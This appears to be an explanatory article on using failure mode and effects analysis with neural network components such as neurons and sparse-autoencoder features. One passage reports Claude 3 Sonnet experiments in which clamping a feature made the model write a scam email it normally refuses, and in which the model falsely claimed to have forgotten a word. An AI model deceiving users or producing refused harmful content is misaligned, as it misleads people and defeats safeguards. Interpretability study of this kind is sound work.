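# Features and circuits as components in failure mode and effects analysis of neural networks

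## How FMEA divides a system into components

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system, identifies the ways each part could fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page for safety engineers, *FMEA/FMECA*, the method goes back to a US military procedure of November 1949. NASA used it during the Apollo programme in the 1960s, and other industries, notably car making, adopted it later. It is now compulsory for some systems, including ships that automatically hold their position at sea.

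FMEA is awkward to apply to a trained neural network. The network's parts are easy to count, but nobody designed them to do particular jobs or recorded what each one is for. In FMEA, a component is a part of the system with a function that it can fail to perform. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found several kinds of internal unit that might meet this definition.

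### The procedure

The steps of FMEA are much the same wherever engineers use it. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) set them out for military equipment and excluded software. The general international standard, the IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC 60812:2018), also covers software and processes that include human action. Lindsey's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) gives the definitions for missions at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

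The analyst begins by defining what the system has to do, in which phases of its life and in what environment, and what counts as failure. The Department of Defense calls for failure to be stated in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits for each output, rather than as a general aim such as "the pump should work well." It also calls for block diagrams that show how the parts depend on one another, with every block numbered so that an analyst can trace a failure from one block to the next.

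The analyst next breaks the system into components, to a depth called the indenture level. At what Lindsey calls the black-box level, the components are whole units, such as a replaceable electronics box, and a fault inside a unit counts only as a cause of that unit's failure. At the piece-part level, the components are individual resistors and bearings. The analyst chooses the level but must keep it constant within one analysis.

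The same event therefore moves to a different place in the worksheet when the level of analysis changes. Lindsey gives the example of a spacecraft's attitude control subsystem, which keeps the craft pointing the right way. A jammed wheel can cause the loss of a reaction wheel assembly, a spinning device that turns the craft. In the analysis of the whole subsystem, the loss of that assembly is itself a cause, and the failure mode is "loss of pointing".

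Analysts can list the items for an FMEA in two ways. They normally use what the Department of Defense calls the hardware approach when they can identify each item uniquely from schematics, drawings and other design data, and they usually work from the parts upward. When they cannot identify the items, or the system is too complex for the hardware approach, they use the functional approach, listing the outputs that the system and its subdivisions should produce and asking how each could go wrong. Analysts of complex systems may combine the two.

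After listing the components, the analyst writes down the failure modes of each one. Lindsey defines a failure mode as the manner or observable state of a failure or undesired outcome. A failure mechanism is the means by which the failure produces the mode, and each mechanism has one or more causes. For example, if a bearing does not move, the failure mode is "no motion". The mechanism might be that the bearing has seized, and the cause might be the wrong lubricant or dirt. A bearing can also stop moving because it has fractured or lost its power supply upstream, so a single mode can have several mechanisms with quite different remedies.

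To decide when to stop adding failure modes, an analyst can check each component against the Department of Defense's minimum set of conditions: it operates too early, fails to operate when it should, works intermittently, fails to stop when it should, loses its output, or delivers a degraded output. The last entry covers any other conditions specific to the system.

For each failure mode, the analyst then traces the failure effects, which are the consequences for the operation, function or status of an item. These effects have three levels: the local effect on the component, the effect at the next level up, and the ultimate effect on the system. Lindsey's ground rules allow only one failure mode at a time, with everything else working as designed. This keeps the analysis manageable, since a system of a thousand parts has nearly half a million pairs of parts that could fail together.

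Finally, the analyst records detection, which is how an operator or an automatic check would pick up the failure, and compensation, which is what would limit the damage. In a sample worksheet from the UK Ministry of Defence, one component is a ship's sea chest, the compartment through which sea water enters to fill the ballast tanks. If it is blocked, the tanks do not fill and the ship loses stability. The crew would notice from valve position indicators and tank-level readings. They could clear the chest with steam, and the ship has three other sea chests. Many analysts then rank the failure modes, which Lindsey does by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and detection or prevention. FMEA with a ranking step is called FMECA, where the C stands for criticality.

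### A pressure sensor that reads low

A hypothetical example shows how the columns relate. A tank holds compressed gas at 10 bar and is rated for 11 bar. A controller reads sensor A and keeps the inlet valve open until the reading reaches 10 bar. Sensor B measures the same pressure and feeds only an alarm, which sounds when the two readings differ by more than 1 bar. A mechanical relief valve opens at 11 bar. Sensor A then starts reading 2 bar below the true pressure.

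| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TANK-07 |
| Component | Pressure sensor A |
| Function | Report tank pressure to the controller, within 0.1 bar |
| Failure mode | Reads low |
| Mechanism and causes | Zero point has shifted, because of ageing, temperature cycling or faulty calibration |
| Local effect | Reading is 2 bar below true pressure |
| Next-level effect | Controller keeps the inlet valve open after the tank has reached 10 bar |
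| Ultimate effect | Pressure rises to 11 bar and the relief valve vents gas continuously. Without the relief valve the tank would reach 12 bar and might rupture |
| Detection | Alarm on the difference between sensors A and B |
| Prevention and mitigation | Calibration check before installation; operator closes the inlet valve by hand |

The trace depends on knowing what the sensor is connected to. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book on protective instruments, points out that engineers sometimes have to understand the application before they can classify an instrument's failure as safe or dangerous. If the sensor were in a circuit that shuts a machine down when pressure drops, the same low reading would only stop the machine unnecessarily.

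Lindsey uses the term "single-point failure" only for a failure that prevents the system from doing what it must, with no redundancy, alternative procedure or other means to compensate. In this row, the failure of sensor A is not a single-point failure for the safety of the tank, because the relief valve holds the pressure at 11 bar. It would become one if the relief valve, sensor B and its alarm were all removed.

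Common-cause failure is harder to see from a single row. Lindsey defines it as several failures with the same external cause, such as vibration, radiation or miscalibration. Suppose a technician calibrated both sensors against the same faulty gauge. Both read 2 bar low, so the difference between them is zero and the alarm stays silent. Each sensor's row in the worksheet is correct, but neither row describes this situation. Lindsey's remedy is to go through the finished worksheet, pick out the failure modes that share a cause, and collect them in a separate table.

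If the relief valve has rusted shut, nobody will know until it is needed. The Department of Defense relaxes the rule of one failure at a time for undetectable failures, and the analyst must also look for a second failure that would be critical or catastrophic in combination with the hidden one. For the rusted valve, a low reading from sensor A is an obvious candidate.

### Why engineers trust a finished worksheet

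The UK Ministry of Defence describes the primary use of FMEA as verifying that single component failures cannot cause catastrophic system failure. No number of successful tests can establish this for every component, because an untested component might be the exception. A worksheet can support the claim because its list of components is finite and comes from the design drawings, which predate the analysis and which the factory used to build the system. A reviewer can check the worksheet against the parts list without relying on the analyst, so people outside the project can also use it as evidence. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the IEC standard, lists certification and assurance among the possible uses.

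*FMEA(C) limits*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, states that the systematic procedure guarantees that the analysis covers every failure mode if the breakdown omits no element and the analyst knows and uses all the possible failure modes of each element.

Much of the paperwork in FMEA records what the analysis leaves out, so that others can challenge the omissions. The Department of Defense lets analysts leave components out but requires a list of the omitted items with a reason for each. NASA's guidance on applying FMEA to software includes sample ground rules that exempt tubing, mounting brackets and electrical wiring. Lindsey treats failure modes the same way. An analyst who removes one as too improbable to matter records it in an exclusion table, and reviewers use a checklist that includes checking whether all failure modes are there.

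Even for ordinary machinery, analysts may not know every way a component can fail. Engineering drawings don't list the ways a valve can fail, so engineers learn them from test data, published collections of failure modes, and experience with similar valves. A new kind of part may fail in a way nobody has seen. NASA lists dependence on the analyst's knowledge and on accurate documentation among FMEA's problems.

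Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only single failures. Techniques de l'Ingénieur cautions that the method does not list common modes exhaustively or evaluate combinations of failures systematically. The UK Ministry of Defence says the analysis produces a lot of unnecessary documentation for systems with a fair amount of redundancy, and recommends it mainly for reasonably simple designs.

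### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token.

Inside the transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn takes the residual stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

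A typical layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. The second part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and contains the neurons. In the simplest version a neuron multiplies the numbers in its input **x** by its own weights **w**, sums the products, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed curve *f*, which in many designs flattens negative totals to zero or close to it:

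*a* = *f*(**w** · **x** + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by *a* and adds the product to the residual stream.

A neural network's design documents specify its architectural parts exactly. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per token. An analyst could number all of these parts within a few hours.

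The parts of a neural network get their functions from training. The weights start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on a vast amount of text, measures how far its predictions are from the actual next token, and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but not what each neuron responds to. If neuron 1,507 in layer 6 comes to respond to dates, that will not be in any specification. The neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers look for other units, such as learned features, to use in place of neurons.

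To find out what an internal unit does, researchers can switch it off, a technique called ablation. They run the network on a set of inputs, run it again on the same inputs while holding the unit's activation at a fixed value, and compare the outputs. The fixed value may be zero. It may also be the unit's average over many inputs, since the unit may rarely be zero in normal use, and the rest of the network may then go wrong only because the value is unusual. Some researchers instead substitute the activation that the unit had on a different input.

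Ablation resembles the "loss of output" line of an FMEA, except that researchers measure the effect on the real system, while an FMEA analyst would normally work it out from a diagram. But the analyst of the gas tank knew what sensor A was for before imagining its failure. An analyst filling in the worksheet for a neuron in GPT-2 can easily enter its name but has to leave its function blank.

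## What it would mean for a component of a trained network to fail

A neuron in a trained network can fail in two ways. In an execution fault, it stops computing the function its trained weights define, perhaps because a damaged memory chip has altered one of them. In a learned error, it computes that function correctly, but the result is wrong for the input.

Suppose a neuron in a language model activates on dates, and later layers use it to work out when things happened. A user asks when George Orwell's novel *1984* came out. The neuron activates strongly on the title, and the model answers 1984 instead of 1949. An engineer checking the neuron's arithmetic would find nothing to repair. The neuron has still failed if its function was to detect dates, but no designer specified that function.

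Researchers also call a neuron "dead" when its activation is zero on every input. This is an execution fault if broken hardware has silenced the neuron, but not if the weights keep its total input below zero, because the neuron then still computes its formula correctly.

### Faults in the arithmetic

Execution faults are the easier kind to analyse. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) worked out how many neurons a network can lose before its output becomes unacceptable. They treated each neuron as a device that can fail independently of the others. A "crashed" neuron sends nothing, which the next layer receives as zero. A "Byzantine" neuron (the term comes from distributed computing) sends an arbitrary value.

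Their simplest result concerns a network with a single layer of neurons, whose activations all lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest error that users can accept, ε′ the largest error of the intact network, and *w* the size of the largest weight connecting any neuron to the output. The output stays acceptable after any *N* neurons crash, provided that

*N* ≤ (ε − ε′) / *w*

A neuron's output is at most 1, so a crash shifts the network's output by at most *w*, the largest weight. *N* crashes shift it by at most *N* × *w*, which must not exceed the margin between ε′, the intact network's maximum error, and ε, the error users can accept. If ε is 0.10, ε′ is 0.04 and *w* is 0.02, the network can lose any three neurons. The worst case occurs when the neurons with the largest weights crash on an input that would have driven them close to 1. The margin exists only because builders normally give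 a network more neurons than the task needs.

In a deeper network the error passes through every later layer. In the worst case, each layer multiplies it by the product of the number of working neurons in the layer, the largest weight leading into them, and the steepness of the activation curve. For a layer of 1,000 neurons with weights up to 0.05 and a steepness of ¼, the factor is 12.5, so three such layers could magnify an error almost 2,000 times. In a follow-up, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) acknowledged that such worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic on average, but the alternative of testing every combination of failures on every possible input is impossible. No network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron if there is no limit on the value it can send.

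Something close to an FMEA of neurons therefore already exists for this kind of failure. It matters mainly for neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that build neurons as physical devices. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) had this hardware in mind when they extended the analysis to random crashes in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. Language models normally run as software on conventional processors, where a hardware fault is likely to disrupt many neurons together. Most language models also use activation functions with no upper limit, so an analyst would have to find some other limit on the activations before using the bound.

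### Software that was broken all along

Learned errors resemble bugs in ordinary software. According to NASA's handbook, software does not wear out and break, but is "either functional or already broken", without anyone knowing it. A programming mistake may be in the code for years before an input triggers it. Likewise, the weights that produced the wrong answer about Orwell's novel were in place before the user typed the question.

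That neural networks don't wear out is therefore no reason to rule out FMEA for them. In a software FMEA, an analyst can suppose that a module delivers a value out of range, or that a command arrives out of sequence, and trace what would follow without having found a bug. An analyst of a neural network could likewise suppose that the date neuron is active where there is no date.

The definition of failure is harder to apply to a neural network. NASA considers a system or component to have failed when it cannot perform its required functions to the required standard. Software requirements are written in documents, and where these lack detail, the handbook tells analysts to interview the developers. Interviews would not help with a neuron, because its developers do not know its purpose either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu et al., 2026),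 states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

As early as 1996, Paven's thesis *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, written with the certification company Lloyd's Register, observed that neural networks come without a rigorous specification of what they do, and that most of the usual methods for assessing software therefore leave some aspects of safety uncovered.

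A network as a whole has some requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, gives the example of a component that must identify pedestrians. Engineers can state that requirement and trace it to the hazard of hitting someone, but nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers instead supply a training set, which is necessarily incomplete.

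A single neuron doesn't have even a general requirement. An analyst looks at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, labels it "dates", and counts any departure from the label as a failure. But when the neuron activates on the title *1984*, the label may be wrong. If it should have been "four-digit numbers that look like years", the neuron worked correctly and something in a later layer failed.

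NASA advises analysts who cannot get information to write down their guess and discuss it with people outside their field, who may be able to correct it. This works when a few entries are uncertain and somebody knows the answer, but in a worksheet for neurons, every entry in the function column would be a guess.

### Where functions come from

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem, since nobody specified a heart's function either. They have proposed several accounts of biological function, two of which have opposite implications for malfunction.

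The first account is due to Robert Cummins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) explains that, on this account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, the heart pumps blood, which contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. This account suits interpretability research well, because a researcher who ablates a neuron and watches the output change is measuring this kind of contribution.

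Causal-role functions do not allow for malfunction, however, and Cummins explicitly rejected the demand that they should. On this account, if a hole in the septum prevents a heart from circulating enough blood to sustain life, the heart lacks that function rather than failing at it. A part can also have a causal role in disease or death. Similarly, the date neuron has one role in the model's correct answers and another in its mistake about Orwell, and the account gives no basis for calling the mistake a failure.

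The rival account defines functions by their history. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Noses support glasses, but that is not why noses exist, so it is not their function. Ruth Millikan developed a related view based on natural selection. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) summarises her view as holding that a mechanism has a proper function if selection favoured its states because they systematically guided behaviour that mattered for reproduction. On such an account, a heart that cannot pump blood still has the function of pumping it, and so can malfunction, because it exists as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood.

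Training somewhat resembles selection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the idea that a history of learning, like one of natural selection, can set standards of success. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Activation patterns inside it come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights through which those patterns lead to the answer "panda". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this idea to language models and ties the function of a configuration of weights to its role in reducing the loss, the measure of prediction error during training. If the date neuron has its weights because activating on dates improved predictions, activating on the title of a novel could count as a malfunction.

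Training history is the more promising basis for defining malfunction, but it may not determine what a component's function is. If nearly all the year-like numbers in the training text were years, "activates on dates" and "activates on year-like numbers" explain the loss equally well as descriptions of a neuron's function. They disagree about whether the neuron is failing when it activates on a year-like number that isn't a year.

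What training rewards may also differ from what users need. For example, a unit might help a model reproduce a popular misconception about a medicine because the misconception appeared often in the training text. A safety analyst reviewing a medical assistant would have to record this as a failure, even though the unit does what training shaped it to do.

Historical accounts also face an old philosophical objection. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a being with the same internal organisation as a person but none of the history. The equivalent here would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. On such an account, its neurons would have no selected functions and so could not malfunction. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model to every question, and an engineer would surely want the same worksheet for both. *The Concept of Representation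 in ML* (2026) replies that such a system's states can acquire content once it interacts with its environment and learns from feedback, but this is little help for a model whose weights no longer change.

An analyst could define a neuron's failure without a theory of what training selected for, by taking the standard of success from the whole system and the neuron's role from experiments. For example, if users require correct dates and experiments show that a neuron contributes to them, the neuron fails when its own activation causes a required answer to be wrong. This definition is probably the closest to what engineers mean by failure.

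Under this approach, however, the neuron's function depends on which requirements the analyst has listed and which inputs the experiments covered. The analyst also has to distinguish a neuron that fails from one that responds properly to bad information from earlier layers. In the earlier gas tank example, sensor A failed, while the controller worked as designed on a false reading. The analyst could tell which one had failed because the controller had a specification. For a neuron, the analyst needs to know what the activation should have been given the values the neuron received, and a label like "dates" gives only a rough idea of that.

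### Attempts to apply safety analysis to networks

One way to address the missing specification is to build networks from parts that have one. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly objected that typical networks scatter their behaviour across the weights "in incomprehensible fashion", which leaves nothing for hazard analysis to examine. They considered good test results insufficient and wanted analytical evidence that a network represents the intended function, ideally from a design in which every parameter has a meaningful description.

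*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) proposes a process in which experts write what they know as if-then rules, and an algorithm converts the rules into neurons and weights. Training refines the rules. A second algorithm then extracts them so that analysts can look for hazards, correct a rule by hand if necessary, and put it back. Kurd and Kelly's own design, the safety critical artificial neural network, uses fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "temperature is high" can be partly true. They applied it to aircraft engines in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) and developed it further in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), where constraints derived from hazard analysis mitigate the failure modes.

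A rule is a good component because anyone who knows engines can read "if the temperature is high, reduce the fuel" and say what it would mean for the rule to be wrong. But Kurd and Kelly's approach depends on starting with readable rules, and today's language models start from random weights. Kurd and Kelly also recognised that constraints tight enough for a safety argument could limit how well a network performs.

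Salay and colleagues doubted that a network needs its own list of failure modes. Some faults in published catalogues only appear to concern neural networks. A neuron that randomly changes its connections during operation, for instance, is a fault in the software that runs the network. Others are specific to machine learning, such as faults in the training set or the learning algorithm. But in their view these faults can only raise the error rate, so they all lead to one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software fails the same way, and they concluded that the existing recommendations for failure analysis apply unchanged.

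If the whole network is treated as one component, "incorrect output" is a reasonable failure mode, but a very coarse one. A pressure sensor's failures could likewise all be listed as "incorrect reading", but a low reading overfills the tank, while a high one only stops the filling too early. Similarly, a self-driving car produces an incorrect output both when it fails to detect a pedestrian and when it brakes for one who isn't there. At a lower indenture level, the incorrect output becomes a failure effect, and the failure modes are whatever went wrong inside the network.

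Their stronger objection is that there may be no usable lower level. They considered a network that drives a car directly from raw sensor data. Even if researchers could extract units with distinct functions from it, those units would have emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. They recommended that the standard not encourage such designs. Having to repeat the analysis for every retrained version is a serious practical burden, but each worksheet describes one version of a product, so a later version doesn't make it wrong. It would be a bigger problem if two analysts found different units in the same set of weights.

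Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no FMEA that uses learned features as its components. One may exist elsewhere, such as in a company's internal files. The closest published work differs from FMEA in what it lists or in the direction of the analysis.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply FMEA to a clinical workflow in which the machine-learning system is one step. They point out that particle accelerators have an almost uncountable number of parts that could fail, yet clinics already treat patients safely with them by analysing the process around the machine. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) classifies software faults in the parts of a network that handle attention, not things the network has learned.

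Two other methods do examine individual neurons, but they start from failures already observed. *DeepFault* (2019) records how each hidden neuron behaves over a set of tests and uses the results to identify suspicious neurons. *NeuReasoner* (2026) searches the middle layer of a reasoning model for groups of neurons that contribute to known kinds of reasoning failure. In one model working on mathematics problems, failures within a single step traced mainly to the MLP and failures between steps to the attention heads. NASA would class this backward search with fault tree analysis, which starts from a system failure and looks for its possible causes. Such a search can explain known failures but gives no assurance about failures that no test has triggered.

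### Four conditions for a component list

The attraction of FMEA is that it runs forward from a complete list of parts. For the internal units of a neural network to play the same role, an argument like this would have to hold:

1. The list accounts for everything in the network that affects its output (coverage).
2. A second analyst, working independently on the same network, would arrive at the same list (identity).
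3. Each item has a function, stated precisely enough to tell when the item fails at it (function).
4. An analyst can follow the effects of each failure to the output (traceability).
5. Therefore, checking every item on the list supports the claim that the analysis has missed no failure mode.

These four conditions are criteria for comparing candidate units, based on what makes an FMEA worksheet convincing for ordinary machinery. No FMEA standard contains them in this form.

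It matters that the list of components covers the whole network, because a failure in an unlisted part has no row in the worksheet. Whether there must be only one correct list is more open to dispute. Two different lists could both be complete, just as an engineer can describe the same pump by its hardware or by its functions. But someone would then have to show how the lists correspond, or a reviewer could not tell whether an item missing from one list was an omission.

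Under the function condition, failure modes are easier to list for a neuron or feature than for ordinary machinery. A valve can fail in ways nobody has thought of, but an activation is a single number, which can only be too high or too low for the input. If analysts knew the right value, the list of failure modes would be short and complete. Each entry would still cover an endless variety of inputs, so analysts could not tell from a finished worksheet which prompts cause the failure. Traceability is difficult because one activation can influence thousands of later units, and some of them may cancel its effect.

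For execution faults on hardware where neurons fail separately, a list of neurons and connections comes close to meeting all four conditions. The architecture determines the list, the formula defines each component's function, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds relate a fault to the output. For learned errors, there is no function to list for each of these components, which is why researchers have turned to other units.

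A list that meets only some of the conditions may still be useful, because it can lead analysts to failures they would otherwise overlook, but it would not rule out others. NASA names "the questionable benefit of the incomplete failure modes list" among the problems of FMEA even for human-written software.

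## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the function column harder to fill in than it would be for a neuron that activated only on dates. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in another family of language models, but they could recover single concepts cleanly by combining a few neurons.

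That second result fits an idea that, as Barez and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed in 1986: a network can spread its representation of a concept across many units. In such a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activations, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The natural component is then a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across a layer's activations, such as "neuron 12 up, neuron 40 down by half as much". Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept.

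Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Two neurons could store one feature as "both up" and another as "one up, the other down". Each neuron would respond to both features, but an analyst who found the right two directions could separate them perfectly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active as well. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

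### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, Elhage and colleagues found, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart:

**w**₁ = (1, 0),  **w**₂ = (−½, √3⁄2),  **w**₃ = (−½, −√3⁄2)

The network stores an input by adding up the vectors of the active features. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's vector. Each feature's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and of cos 120°, or −0.5, with either of the others.

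| Active features | Reading on 1 | Reading on 2 | Reading on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a single active feature comes out perfectly. If two features are active, each comes out at half strength, and if three are active, they cancel completely.

A network can still do well with this arrangement. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. If the network gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignored feature 3, its squared error would be 1 whenever feature 3 appeared, or 0.01 on average. The triangle makes errors only when features coincide, on about 0.03% of inputs, and its average error is about 0.00015. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, small networks adopted superposition when features were sparse. When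 features were always active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest.

Errors are hard to record in an FMEA when two features are active at once. Feature 1 reads 0.5 because feature 2 is also present, and vice versa. Each would have read correctly alone, so the error can't be assigned to either feature. A worksheet with one row per feature has no row for this error, and a million features form far too many pairs to list separately.

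Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results applied to real networks. In 2026, some researchers argued that real neurons are much cleaner than the hypothesis implies.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network meant to separate out the features of another network. Researchers record the other network's activations on a large amount of text and train the SAE to reproduce them from a few features at a time. The version below comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

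Let **x** be the recorded activations for one token, for example its residual stream. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i* in the dictionary, which has many more features than **x** has numbers:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢ is a list of weights and *b*ᵢ a constant that can act as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant vector **c**:

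**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights and constants to minimise the average over many tokens of

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total amount of activation, weighted by λ. The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

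This formula has no term for meaning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can understand. Researchers have to check afterwards whether low loss has produced such features.

The penalty also distorts the activations. Take a single feature whose direction has length 1 and whose true amount is *a*. The autoencoder minimises (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, and the answer is *f* = *a* − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a true amount of 1 comes out as 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

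**f** = TopK(*W*(**x** − **c**)),  *L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²

The matrix *W* holds the encoder weights of all the features. Since *k* fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 this way. However, the TopK rule sets a feature to zero whenever *k* others score higher, so a feature can be inactive on a text that contains its concept because the text also contains many other concepts.

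### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had tried sparse autoencoders mostly on small models before Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

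Some features stood for particular people, countries and landmarks. One activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others were more abstract, such as one that activated on the names of programming functions that add numbers, including functions that did so by calling another function. Other features represented software backdoors, flattery, deception and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from these, because a model can have a feature for deception without being deceptive.

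To test whether the features affected the output, the researchers clamped them, holding a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model ran. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a scam-email feature could make it write a scam email it would normally refuse to write. In another test, a user told Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot do this. With a feature for internal conflict at twice its maximum, Sonnet instead revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

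Templeton and colleagues also switched off Sonnet's features one at a time. Sonnet answered "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened that answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation. An analyst who looked only at the most active features would miss many of those whose failure matters. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less clear results.

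Researchers have since trained dictionaries on other parts of the network. Barez and colleagues survey transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and crosscoders, whose features span several layers. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), transcoder features were easier to describe than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the descriptions stayed more accurate when the features activated weakly.

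Researchers also rely less on existing text for examples of what activates a feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model to generate text that should activate a given feature. The best of eight attempts succeeded for 89% of 512 features from a dictionary of 131,000. For 31% of the features, the generated text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a 10-million-token sample of ordinary text. A safety analyst would want to know about those inputs, because a sample of ordinary text evidently does not show the full range of a feature's behaviour.

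### A worksheet entry for one feature

The code error feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary is a good candidate for a worksheet, because Templeton and colleagues tested both what activates it and what it does. It activated on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input to functions. It did not activate on typing errors in English prose. A draft entry might look like this, with "activate on errors in computer code" as the inferred function:

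| | Activates without cause | Stays silent | Activates at the wrong strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Correct code | Code that divides by zero | A trivial slip produces a very high activation |
| Possible mechanism | Interference from other features | Threshold too high; stronger features crowd it out | Interference; shrinkage from the sparsity penalty |
| Effect on the output | Model reports an error that does not exist | Model predicts a result as if the code had no bug | Unknown |
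| Evidence for the effect | Clamping to a large positive value | Clamping to a large negative value | None |
| Detection | Run the code | Run the code | None, because the right strength is unknown |

The first two columns are better than anything an analyst could write for a typical polysemantic neuron. But their evidence row has a weakness, because ReLU keeps activations from falling below zero, so a feature cannot take a large negative value in normal use. A feature that was merely inactive might have a much smaller effect. *Case Study*, an unsigned critique of research on features, makes a similar objection to clamping at 5 to 10 times the typical activation, which may push the model into a state it would never reach otherwise.

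It is also unclear when a code error feature's inactivity counts as a failure. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many features represent different kinds of code error, so if one feature is inactive on a particular bug, another may represent that kind of bug.

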